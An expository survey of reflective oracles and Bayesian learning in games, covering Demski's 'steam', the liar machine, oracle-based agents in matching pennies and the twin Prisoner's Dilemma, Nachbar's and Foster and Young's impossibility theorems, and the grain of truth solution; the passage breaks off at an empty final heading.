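The agent in the five-and-ten problem assigns zero probability to taking the better act, and so never takes it. In the blog post *Steam*, which grew out of a discussion with Sahil Kulshrestha, Abram Demski asks whether an agent's commitment to a plan might be just its credence, or subjective probability, that it will carry the plan out. "Steam" is his word for what a plan gains as someone goes from toying with an idea to working on nothing else. On this account, the simplest one, a plan gains steam when the agent sees evidence that it will follow the plan. For example, each time a dieter resists a cookie, they learn that they tend to resist cookies, and the diet gains a little steam. Demski suggests that the better act in the five-and-ten problem might have too little steam.

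The account explains how self-doubt can sustain itself. Demski describes an agent that is good at puzzles but believes it is bad at them. It avoids puzzles, gives up early, and prepares for failure when it has to face one, so for most purposes it is bad at them. Much the same happens if the agent knows it is good at puzzles but doesn't know that it knows, because it then expects its later self to give up. Demski suggests that willpower may be largely this kind of self-trust, which lets an agent coordinate with itself over time.

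But a high credence isn't enough for commitment. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in someone's brain and tell him they will make him decide to take a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he is sure he will walk, but he hasn't yet decided to. A low credence doesn't rule out commitment, since people sincerely resolve to do things they know they may fail to do.

Demski treats the credence account as only a first approximation. He then suggests that steam is whatever *moves* the probabilities of an agent's acts, such as the time and attention it gives to a plan. In some designs, an agent starts with a probability for each act and can shift these only by a limited amount, so it has a fixed amount of steam. This second account fits Hieronymi's example better, because the man with the chip has put no effort of his own into the walk. It also fits the procrastination paradox,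 which Demski mentions, in which an agent that is certain it will do something later can always put it off today, and so may never do it.

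## Reflective oracles: answering questions about machines that ask the same oracle

A predictor that always gives a definite yes or no can't correctly forecast every machine that consults it, because some machine will do the opposite of what is predicted. Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the predictor sometimes answer at random. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, including machines that consult it. Two machines that use it can predict each other without running each other, so there is no infinite regress, and the random answers prevent contradiction. There are many reflective oracles, and agents may behave differently with each.

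### The definition

In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can consult in a single step, however hard the question. The programs in this section can also toss coins with any rational probability of heads.

A query consists of a machine M and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take first the machines that are certain to halt and output 0 or 1. For these, an oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

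- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle always answers 0.

M has access to the same oracle. If M's probability is exactly *p*, the definition allows any answer, including a random one with any bias. The oracle draws its answer independently on each call, so two machines that make the same query in this case may get different answers.

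We can therefore describe an oracle by a table that gives, for each query, the probability of the answer 1. The definition doesn't give a method for filling in the table. Changing one entry changes how some machines behave, which may make other entries wrong, so we have to check all the entries together.

A machine can use repeated yes-or-no questions to find another machine's probability to any desired precision. It asks the oracle about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. It never runs the other machine, so two machines can do this to each other and both halt.

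Machines that may run forever need an extra rule. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise never stops. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.4 between the two outputs, answering as if M output 1 with some fixed probability *q* between 0.5 and 0.9. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) includes *q* in the definition.

### The liar machine

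In this setting, the contrary machine M from the start of the report queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

1. If 1 − x is more than ½, the oracle must always answer 1. Then *x* is 1 and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − x is less than ½, the oracle must always answer 0. Then *x* is 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
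3. So 1 − x is ½, and *x* is ½ too. M outputs 1 exactly half the time, the query is tied, and the definition allows the oracle to answer with a fair coin.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 at equal probability. At other thresholds the two probabilities differ. If M asks about 0.3 instead of ½, the same reasoning gives 1 − x = 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

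The oracle can answer randomly only when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold. If we ask whether the original liar outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, the answer is always yes, and for 0.51 it is always no. So we can learn that the liar behaves like a fair coin, but not how a particular toss will land. The diagonal argument fails because it needs an answer that a machine can reliably reverse, and reversing a fair coin toss leaves both probabilities at one half.

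### Why a consistent oracle exists

The liar involves a single query, but a reflective oracle has to give consistent answers to infinitely many, about machines that may all query the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument over the whole table of answers to prove that this is possible.

The liar shows why randomising matters. If we plot *x* along the bottom of a square and the answer probabilities that the definition allows up the side, the only allowed value is 1 to the left of ½ and 0 to the right. At ½ any probability is allowed, so the graph includes the whole vertical line there, which crosses the diagonal at ½. If the oracle had to choose between 0 and 1 at ½ too, the graph would jump over the diagonal, and no answer would be consistent.

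Brouwer's theorem doesn't cover graphs with vertical lines, but a generalisation by Shizuo Kakutani does. It applies to rules that assign each point a set of allowed points instead of a single point. The set must never be empty and must contain everything between any two of its members, and the graph must include its own edges. Allowing only the definite answers 0 and 1 in a tie would break the second condition.

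The full proof goes as follows.

1. A candidate table contains the probability of the answer 1 for each query. It also contains, for each machine in each state it could be in, the probability that the machine will go on to output 1.
2. Each candidate determines which tables may follow it. In these, the entry for a query (M, p) must be 1 if the candidate's probability for M is above *p*, and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, the entry can be anything.
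3. The entry for a machine must match the result of its next step. If the machine halts, the entry is its output. After an ordinary step, it is the candidate's probability for the new state. For a coin toss or an oracle call, it is the average over the two possible new states, weighted by how likely each is.
4. Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, guarantees that some table is among its own allowed successors. The query entries in that table form a reflective oracle.

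The third step only ever looks one step ahead, so the proof never has to run a machine that runs another machine.

Kusum explains why a more powerful oracle with fixed answers cannot replace randomness in sequence prediction. For any oracle with fixed answers, the best predictor for the sources defined using that oracle is too hard to compute with it. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also brings in new sources, and it cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class. With a reflective oracle, the class contains its own best predictor, so a universal predictor can be part of the world it predicts.

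### An agent that makes one call

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The agent has a program W(*a*) that computes what would happen if it took action *a*. This program can contain other agents. It can also start by picking at random among several hypotheses about the world, to represent the agent's uncertainty. A function *u* gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1.

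The agent can't simply run W(0) and W(1) many times and compare the averages, because another agent inside W might be doing the same to it. Instead it uses a machine E, which outputs 1 with probability

½ × [u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1],

averaged over whatever is random in W. This probability is ½ if the two actions are equally good and higher if action 1 is better. The agent makes a single call, asking whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, and takes the action that matches the answer. By the definition of a reflective oracle, it always takes the better action, and it may do either if they are equally good. If there are more actions, it compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

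In the choice between five and ten dollars, let action 1 be taking the ten, with utility 1, and let taking the five have utility ½. E then outputs 1 with probability ¾, so the agent takes the ten. The agent avoids the trap described earlier because it calculates the value of each choice by putting that choice into W, whether or not it will make that choice, so the ten can't become worthless just because the agent doesn't take it.

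But the agent's designer has to supply W, and so must decide which part of the world counts as the agent's action. In this construction, W(a) changes only the agent's own output and leaves everything else unchanged, including any twin, so the agent follows causal decision theory.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) reject having the agent use the oracle to estimate both utilities and pick the higher, because this method can't deal with ties. No estimate, however precise, can show that two values are exactly equal. A designer could add a fixed rule for close calls, but an opponent could then predict the agent and take advantage of it.

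### Matching pennies

Ties are unavoidable in matching pennies, where the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, and action 1 is heads. The first player plays heads with probability *h* and the second with probability *k*.

For the first player, heads is worth *k* and tails 1 − *k*, so its machine E outputs 1 with probability ½ × [*k* − (1 − *k*) + 1], which equals *k*. For the second player, heads is worth 1 − *h* and tails *h*, so its machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *h*. Each player then asks the oracle its question.

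1. If *k* is more than ½, the first player always plays heads, so *h* is 1. The second player then always plays tails, so *k* is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If *k* is less than ½, the first player always plays tails. The second then always plays heads, so *k* is 1, another contradiction.
3. So *k* is ½. If *h* were above ½, *k* would be 0, and if *h* were below ½, *k* would be 1. So *h* is ½ as well.

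Every reflective oracle must therefore answer both questions randomly, with yes and no equally likely, and the players play the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each player only follows the oracle's answer, so all the randomness in their play comes from those answers.

The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo to avoid Death is playing this game too, with Death as the player who wants to match. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their result to a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An act meets this condition if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is performing that act. Against a player who predicts well, choosing heads or choosing tails fails this test, but tossing a coin passes.

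### From oracles to equilibria and back

The same reasoning applies to any number of these agents in one world. With a reflective oracle, each agent takes an action only if no other action would be better given how the rest behave, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities form an equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions reflectively.

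Game theory usually starts from a list of players and treats them differently from everything else in the world. These agents don't need such a list, because an opponent is just another part of the program W, as a rock would be. Nobody has to tell the agent that it is playing a game. For this reason, Fallenstein and colleagues present the oracle as a foundation for game theory. Leike and colleagues extend the result to games that go on indefinitely, showing that some strategies computable with the oracle respond optimally to one another even in situations that never arise in play.

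Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. We can construct this oracle by entering the equilibrium probabilities in the table as the answers to the agents' questions. These entries satisfy the definition because players in equilibrium randomise only between equally good actions. The existence theorem also covers tables with some entries already fixed, so we can fill in the rest.

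Fallenstein and colleagues also do the reverse and construct oracles from games. They start with a finite set of queries. The machines in these queries make a limited number of oracle calls, and each call is itself a query in the set. For each query (M, p), the game has a main player whose probability of playing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1. Playing 0 gives this player a payoff of *p*, while playing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1. The main player therefore plays 1 when that probability is above *p* and 0 when it is below, as a reflective oracle would answer.

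M may ask the oracle about itself, which is a problem because the main player's payoff then depends on its own probability of playing 1. The game therefore includes extra players who copy the main player and supply the answers to M's calls. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against its own opponent, with payoffs that force the copy to use the main player's probability in equilibrium.

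The liar becomes a game with three players: the main player, one copy and the copy's opponent. The main player gets ½ if it plays 0. If it plays 1, it gets 1 when the copy plays 0 and nothing when the copy plays 1. If the main player and the copy both play 1 with probability *x*, playing 1 earns 1 − *x* on average, and the only equilibrium is at *x* = ½.

Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium, which gives a simpler proof that oracles exist for these finite sets. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will also find the oracle's answers.

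### The twins defect

Suppose two of these agents play the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Action 1 is cooperating, and we divide the payoffs by 3 so that they lie between 0 and 1. If the twin cooperates with probability *c*, cooperating is worth 2*c*/3 and defecting is worth (1 + 2*c*)/3. The difference is −⅓ for every *c*, so E outputs 1 with probability ½ × (−⅓ + 1) = ⅓. This is less than ½, so the oracle always answers 0. Both twins therefore defect, and each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

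The twins can predict each other, since either could ask the oracle about the other and learn that it will defect. They defect because W(1) changes one twin's move and keeps the other's fixed. A designer could write a different W that puts in the same action for both twins. The comparison would then be between 2 points and 1, E would output 1 with probability ⅔, and the twins would cooperate, using the same oracle. So perfect mutual prediction doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, because the oracle can work with either view of what to hold fixed.

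The oracle does help the two copying programs, A and B, that ran each other forever. Instead of running its opponent, each program can ask whether the opponent cooperates with probability greater than ½, then cooperate if the answer is yes and defect if it is no. Both now halt after one call. But the oracle may still make them both cooperate or both defect, and there is now a third possibility, in which both probabilities are exactly ½ and the oracle answers each query by flipping a fair coin. The two flips are independent, so the programs make different moves half the time, although their programmers wanted them to match.

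### Approximating an oracle

The existence proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. That is, a program can search through larger and larger partial tables and, for each entry in the table, make a series of guesses that converge to the right value, although one never knows how close they are.

1. It lists all possible queries in a fixed order. At stage *k*, it gives each of the first *k* queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
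2. It runs the machines in those queries for *k* steps, using the partial table to answer their calls. If the outputs so far already contradict an entry, it discards the table.
3. If the table survives, the program adds the next query and adjusts the old entries slightly. The adjustments get smaller at each stage.
4. If no extension of the table survives, the program goes back a stage and tries another.

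The search can't run out of tables, because a reflective oracle exists, and rounding off its entries gives a table that is never ruled out. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program returns to it only finitely often, and its guesses eventually settle. But an entry that has stayed the same for a million stages may still change at the next. The search is also enormous, with about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten queries. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical.

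Leike and colleagues show that a reflective oracle isn't enough to solve the halting problem, even though it answers questions about the output of every machine. Suppose that some machine could solve the halting problem using whichever reflective oracle it was given, including the limit-computable one. It could then work out where the series of guesses approximating that oracle ends up. So a new machine could calculate the oracle's answer to a question about itself, without asking the oracle that question, and then output the opposite. Its output wouldn't be random, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and this answer would be wrong.

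The oracle can't reveal whether a machine halts because it treats machines that run forever as if they had an output. An oracle may treat such a machine as outputting 1 with any probability, including one that no program can approximate. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, this means that not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. They also extend the limit-computability proof to machines with any finite number of possible outputs, where the oracle's probabilities for all the outputs must add up to one.

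Reflective oracles don't provide a theory of bounded reasoning, because an agent with the oracle gets a perfect answer in one step, however hard the question. The construction doesn't cover how an agent should spend an hour of computing time, or what it should expect from an opponent that has ten times as much. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources, but suggest that the idealised agents may still help to show which features of real systems come from those limits and which come from being part of the world. The twins, for example, defect even with unlimited computing power, so limited resources don't explain their defection.

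### One oracle for everyone

When a game has several equilibria, the oracle, rather than the agents or the game, determines which one the agents play. The agents don't negotiate over it or learn it from experience. The answers they get agree because they come from the same oracle.

If the agents used different oracles, their predictions could fail. Suppose the two copying programs, A and B, would both cooperate if they shared A's oracle and both defect if they shared B's. A cooperates, expecting B to cooperate, and B defects, expecting A to defect. Both predictions are wrong even though each oracle is reflective, because an oracle is accurate only about machines that use it or use no oracle at all.

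Assuming a shared oracle therefore means assuming much of what a theory of equilibrium ought to explain. Players reach an equilibrium because their forecasts of one another agree, and the forecasts agree because they come from the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They consider it sensible when a single agent predicts both itself and its surroundings. More speculatively, they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They also prove that Bayesian players who share an oracle and know the rules of a repeated game can learn to predict one another without knowing each other's strategies at the start.

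### Cooperative oracles

If a reflective oracle chooses among the consistent outcomes for all the agents, perhaps it could choose a good one. An oracle that does this is called a cooperative oracle. It can't help the causal twins, because their only equilibrium is mutual defection. To cooperate, they also need a different decision rule.

Suppose that each twin aims to cooperate with the same probability as the other, which it can do by calling the oracle repeatedly. Any shared probability *x* is then consistent. The twins' moves are independent, so each gets an expected payoff of

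2x² + 3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + x.

Both twins do best when *x* is 1, so a cooperative oracle makes them cooperate for certain.

With more players, it is harder to say what counts as a good outcome. The natural standard is Pareto optimality, which means that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. But suppose that a jailer wants the prisoners to serve as much time as possible and has no influence on what they do. Any change that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including mutual defection. The definition of a cooperative oracle therefore counts a change as an improvement for a player if it helps that player and hurts nobody on whom the player's payoff depends, even if it hurts others. The prisoners' payoffs don't depend on the jailer, so harm to the jailer no longer rules out a change that helps them both. A single oracle can meet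 this standard in all games among finitely many players who depend only on one another.

Pareto optimality doesn't settle every choice. Suppose that two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a board game. Both evenings are Pareto optimal, so the friends' plans still depend on which cooperative oracle they happen to share.

The matching rule has its own weaknesses. If an opponent always cooperates with a probability 0.01 below the agent's (or zero, if that would be negative), the only consistent outcome is mutual defection, which at least discourages opponents from trying to take advantage. Against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, the agent also cooperates, and gets 2 points when it could have had 3.

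It isn't clear what general rule agents should use with a cooperative oracle. One difficulty is resisting greedy opponents without losing everything. Suppose that one player proposes how to divide 100 dollars and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and neither gets anything if it is rejected. A responder known to accept anything will be offered very little, while one who insists on 90 dollars will get nothing from an equally stubborn proposer. A more moderate responder could reject any offer of *x* dollars below 50 with probability (50 − x)/(100 − x). The proposer then expects exactly 50 dollars from any such offer, so asking for more than half gains nothing. If the proposer honestly thinks that 60 to 40 is fair, the responder rejects the offer only one time in six, so the proposer expects 50 dollars and the responder about 33. But this rule works only if the responder already has some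 idea of a fair division, and the oracle doesn't provide one.

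## Bayesian players who learn each other's strategies

Agents that share a reflective oracle can look up one another's probabilities. Players without one have to learn from experience, which economists study using games that repeat forever. Each player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the other might be using. After every round, the player updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each strategy's probability by the chance that strategy gave to the move just seen, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to one. It then plays a best response, a strategy with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. Later payoffs count for less. The examples below use a discount factor of 0.9, so a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now.

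A strategy covers the whole game, so a player's prior has to include how the other will react to its moves. The other player is also learning, so its reactions depend on its own beliefs about the first player. This creates the same regress in the players' priors as in the two programs that ran each other.

### Why forecasts converge

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that such players learn to predict each other if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually in use. A "grain of truth" in each prior is enough, meaning that the prior gives a positive probability, however small, to the other player's actual strategy. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players need to know only their own payoffs.

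Suppose that the prior gives the true strategy a weight of *w*. The player's overall forecast is an average that includes the true strategy with this weight. So it gives any sequence of moves at least *w* times the probability that the true strategy gives it. A forecaster that was badly wrong round after round would eventually break this limit, because the errors multiply. If there are two possible moves, the expected sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite game is at most

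½ ln(1/w).

For a weight of one in a thousand, this is about 3.45, so on average the forecast is wrong by ten percentage points or more in at most 345 rounds. A weight of one in a million only doubles that limit.

An older theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which Kalai and Lehrer built on, extends this to forecasts of the entire future. It requires the player to give positive probability to every event that actually has positive probability. The theorem holds when there is a grain of truth because the ratio of the true probability of the moves so far to the probability the player gave them never exceeds 1/w and, with probability one, converges to a limit. Once the ratio has nearly converged, later moves can hardly change it, so the player's forecast of the rest of the game must be close to the truth. The forecast is then said to merge with the true probabilities.

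If both players best-respond to nearly correct forecasts, neither can gain much by changing strategy, which is almost the definition of a Nash equilibrium. But a player may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. For example, it might cooperate only because it wrongly fears punishment. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains that Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by changing what each player would do in situations that never arise to match what the other expects. This produces an equilibrium in which the players make almost the same moves as before.

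### Why a grain of truth is hard to get

A player can't guarantee a grain of truth by considering every possible strategy. For any forecasting rule, Nachbar describes a strategy that, like the contrary machine, does what the rule considers less likely. It plays heads for certain whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails otherwise, so the rule's forecast is off by at least one half in every round. Every player therefore starts with a limited list of strategies that it could learn to predict. A grain of truth requires the other player's strategy to be on that list, but the other player chooses its strategy as a best response to its own list.

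Nachbar illustrates the difficulty with repeated matching pennies, in which the first player tries to match the second. Each player's list contains three strategies: toss a fair coin every round, always play heads, and always play tails.

If the second player opens with heads, the first can rule out "always tails". Heads is then at least as good as tails against both remaining strategies. So one best response for the first player is to make some opening move, then repeat the second player's opening move forever. By the same reasoning, the second player can best respond by playing the opposite of the first player's opening move in every later round. Neither of these strategies is on the other player's list.

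If both players open with heads, the first plays heads and the second plays tails in every later round, so the first keeps losing. The first player has seen heads once and tails ever since, so it is certain that it faces a fair coin. Heads and tails are equally good against a fair coin, so it has no reason to change. If the opening moves differ, the second player loses every later round instead. Two players who both want to match can also get stuck if they open with different sides, because each switches to the other's side and they continue to mismatch.

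The obvious repair is to add the missing strategies to the lists. Suppose the second player now thinks it quite likely that the first will open with heads and then copy the second player's opening move forever. The second player opens with tails and sees heads. The first player may be a copier, who will now play tails forever, or may always play heads. The second player's best response is to act on the likelier possibility in round two, then play the opposite of the first player's second move from round three on.

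This new strategy isn't on the first player's list. Adding it changes the first player's best response, which the second player must then add to its own list, and so on. Longer lists alone don't help, because a best response to a longer list is usually more complicated than anything on it. The players need a class of strategies that already contains best responses to beliefs about that class. Finding a large class of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

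### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which Wyeth and colleagues restate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a date specific to that strategy or until someone defects, and then defects forever. One further strategy has no such date, so it never defects first.

After the first defection, these opponents defect forever, so the player should do the same. Before it, the only possible history is unbroken mutual cooperation, so the player only has to choose when to defect. The class therefore always contains a best response, whatever the prior.

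With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether it is better to wait before defecting depends on *r*, the probability that the other player, if unprovoked, will cooperate both in this round and in the next. Cooperating now and defecting next round earns 1 point less now than defecting at once, but with probability *r* it earns 3 points next round instead of 1. Waiting is therefore better if 0.9 × 2*r* is more than 1, which means *r* must be above about 0.56.

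Suppose that each player is 80 per cent sure that the other will never defect first. Both cooperate forever, and each becomes more confident with every round. Now suppose that each is 90 per cent sure that the other will defect from round ten on, and spreads the rest of its belief over the other strategies. Both then defect in round nine and never cooperate again. Play settles into an equilibrium in both cases, but the players' priors determine which one.

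Leike and colleagues note that the class no longer always contains a player's best response if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Suppose a player thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will defect from round ten, and a 30 per cent chance that it is playing tit-for-tat. The player does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round ten. If the other cooperates in round ten, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player should accept one round of punishment and go back to cooperating. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because the dated strategies never cooperate again after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

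### Nachbar's impossibility theorems

In the published version of his paper, Nachbar (1997) proved that the trouble in matching pennies is general. He assumed that the players' lists are "neutral", so that nobody has built an equilibrium into them in advance. In particular:

- The lists don't depend on the payoffs, and they treat both players alike.
- If a strategy is on a list, so are trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
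- If a strategy that randomises is on a list, so is some deterministic strategy that only makes moves the first one might make.

For example, the set of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out is neutral. Nachbar showed that if the players' lists are neutral, it can't be true both that each player can learn to predict every strategy on the other's list and that each has a best response on its own list. The theorem covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors at any discount factor. If the players are impatient enough, it also covers every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives.

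1. Take any deterministic strategy on the first player's list. Some strategy for the second player beats it in every round, by working out the first player's move and playing the opposite. This is a trivial variant of the first strategy, so it is on the second player's list.
2. Suppose the second player uses it. By assumption, the first player learns to predict it, and so comes to foresee its own losses. It would do better to change its moves.
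3. The first player's strategy is therefore not a best response to beliefs that allow for this opponent. The same goes for every deterministic strategy on the list.
4. If a strategy that randomises were a best response, every deterministic strategy it might end up following would be one too. At least one of these is on the list, which contradicts step 3.

So if players with neutral lists can learn to predict everything on those lists, their best responses are not on the lists. Each player then does something that the other had ruled out completely. The small Prisoner's Dilemma class doesn't contradict this, because the theorem excludes games where one action is dominant in a single round, as defecting is here. Nachbar concludes that players who both predict and optimise must be partly coordinated before they start to learn.

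In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2005) extended the theorem to players who randomise and settle for a nearly best response. In a 2003 draft, he bases the proof on what he calls an "evil twin", an opposing strategy that makes a player's own strategy a mistake once the player has learned to predict it. In matching pennies, an opponent who always plays heads is an evil twin even to a player who tosses a fair coin every round, because anyone who had learned to predict that opponent would stop tossing the coin.

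Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks the players to learn too much. Convergence to equilibrium requires only that they can learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy on the lists. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with best-responding in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where the players want to match each other's actions.

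### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) assumed that the players are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs, but made no assumptions about which strategies the players consider. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. In the general model, each payoff is a standard amount plus a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins. Each player sees only their own random amounts.

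Suppose first that the players care only about the current round.

1. If both players play heads or tails for certain, their forecasts can't both be good. One of them is about to lose, and with a good forecast it would have made the other move.
2. For both forecasts to be good, at least one player must therefore be about to randomise. A rational player does so only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff.
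3. Suppose the moves so far lead this player to forecast heads with probability 0.127. Its payoffs must then satisfy one particular equation with 0.127 in it.
4. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the player can have made only finitely many forecasts. A payoff drawn from a continuous range has no chance of satisfying any of these equations exactly.

So in every round, at least one player makes a bad forecast. Foster and Young reach the same conclusion for players who care about the future, who are harder to analyse because they can respond to each other in complicated ways without randomising. The theorem applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium involves randomising over all the actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one some player never learns to predict the other,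 and play never settles close to equilibrium. This holds for any prior and any way of learning from the observed moves.

Suppose each player in matching pennies assumes that the other is tossing a biased coin and estimates the bias from past moves. Both are wrong, because in almost every round neither player is randomising. An outside observer might not notice, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails still approach those of the equilibrium. Nachbar's 2003 draft compares players of this kind to people who are each certain of being more sophisticated than their opponent.

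### A class that contains its own best responses

It took 22 years to find a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts, which is why its best response falls outside the class. Reflective oracles avoid this problem. The class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out by tossing coins and consulting one fixed reflective oracle, so it includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. It also contains its own best responses.

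1. *A program can list the whole class.* Normally nobody can list exactly the programs that always produce a move, because no program can tell in general which ones hang. But the oracle treats a program that hangs as if it had an output, so every program defines a strategy.
2. *The class contains a mixture of all its members.* Give the strategies on the list positive weights that add up to one. The mixture forecasts each move by averaging their forecasts, and strategies that have predicted well so far count for more. A program with the oracle can compute this average, so the mixture is itself in the class.
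3. *The mixture is dominant.* It gives any sequence of moves at least *w* times the probability that a strategy with weight *w* gives it, as merging requires.
4. *The best response is in the class.* With the oracle, a program can compare the values of the two actions against the mixture and play the better one, as the agents in the previous section did.

The other player's best response is in the class, so the mixture gives it a positive weight. A player who uses the mixture as its prior therefore never has to add that response later.

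The second step is harder for some priors. A common choice gives more weight to simpler programs, but the weights typically add up to less than one, and a program can approximate them only from below. To turn them into a forecast, the program would have to divide by a total it can't determine. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets the program refer to its own text. The program queries the oracle for the probability that the program itself gave to the moves so far, then divides by that. This avoids circularity because the query concerns only earlier moves and the program never runs itself.

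Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for players who use the mixture as their belief about everyone else. The proof requires that the players know the rules of the repeated game and that its payoffs are computable. For any margin, however small, play eventually comes within that margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays there, with probability one. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy that is at least as good as randomising. The players randomise because they are exactly indifferent between heads and tails at the right moments, and the oracle's random answers then determine which one they play.

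### How the oracle avoids the impossibility theorems

The oracle's class meets most of Nachbar's conditions. The players can learn to predict every strategy in the class, each player has a best response in it, and simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, produce another strategy in it. But the class fails the condition that every randomising strategy must have a deterministic counterpart in the class.

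Wyeth and colleagues give an example of a strategy that no deterministic strategy in the class can match in every round. They number all the programs. In round *t*, the strategy queries the oracle on whether program *t* would now play heads with probability greater than one half, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If program *t* is deterministic, the strategy is certain to make a different move from it in that round.

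The strategy is also a program, so it has a number. In the round with that number, it queries the oracle about its own next move and does the opposite, as the liar machine does, so the oracle has to answer with a fair coin flip. The strategy is therefore not deterministic. Step 4 of Nachbar's argument fails here because every deterministic strategy that this one might end up following lies outside the class.

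Foster and Young's theorem still holds, but it concerns payoffs drawn from a continuous range and allows exceptions with probability zero. The oracle construction uses payoffs that a program can compute, which a random draw from that range has probability zero of producing because there are only countably many programs. Exact ties are possible with these payoffs because the mixture includes programs that sometimes hang, and the oracle can assign their missing probabilities so that heads and tails come out exactly equal.

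The construction therefore shows that rational players can learn to predict each other in games like matching pennies. But it also supports Nachbar's view that some coordination has to come before learning. The shared oracle provides this coordination, which his neutral lists lacked, by adjusting every player's beliefs to fit everyone else's before the first round.

### When the players don't know the game

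Leike and colleagues had studied a harder problem in 2016, in which the players don't know the rules or the payoffs either. A grain of truth is then not enough, because a Bayesian player may think it too dangerous to explore the rules and payoffs. If it believes that pressing a certain button could end all its future rewards, it may never press the button and so never learn that it was harmless. Kalai and Lehrer's players don't have this problem, since they know their own payoffs and see every move.

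The solution is Thompson sampling. The player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, according to its current probabilities. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certainly true, then updates on what it has seen and picks again. It has to stick with each hypothesis long enough to see most of the results that matter to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, rewards more than 44 rounds away make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Sticking with a hypothesis lets the player find out what a long-term plan would bring, which it couldn't do by experimenting only in isolated rounds.

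Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments computable with the oracle, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one. This holds for any computable game, whether or not it has repeated rounds. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist, because an environment containing other players is one of their hypotheses. With a suitable oracle, these strategies are limit-computable.

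The guarantee covers only what a player can still achieve. If a player ruins itself so badly while exploring that nothing it does matters any more, anything it does next counts as a best response.

The 2016 paper also suggested that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's original conditions. According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, it neither proved this nor constructed the required class of strategies. It also wrongly claimed that the players must know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues' later paper supplied the class, the dominant mixture and the convergence proof for ordinary Bayesian players in known games.

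### Learning about a twin

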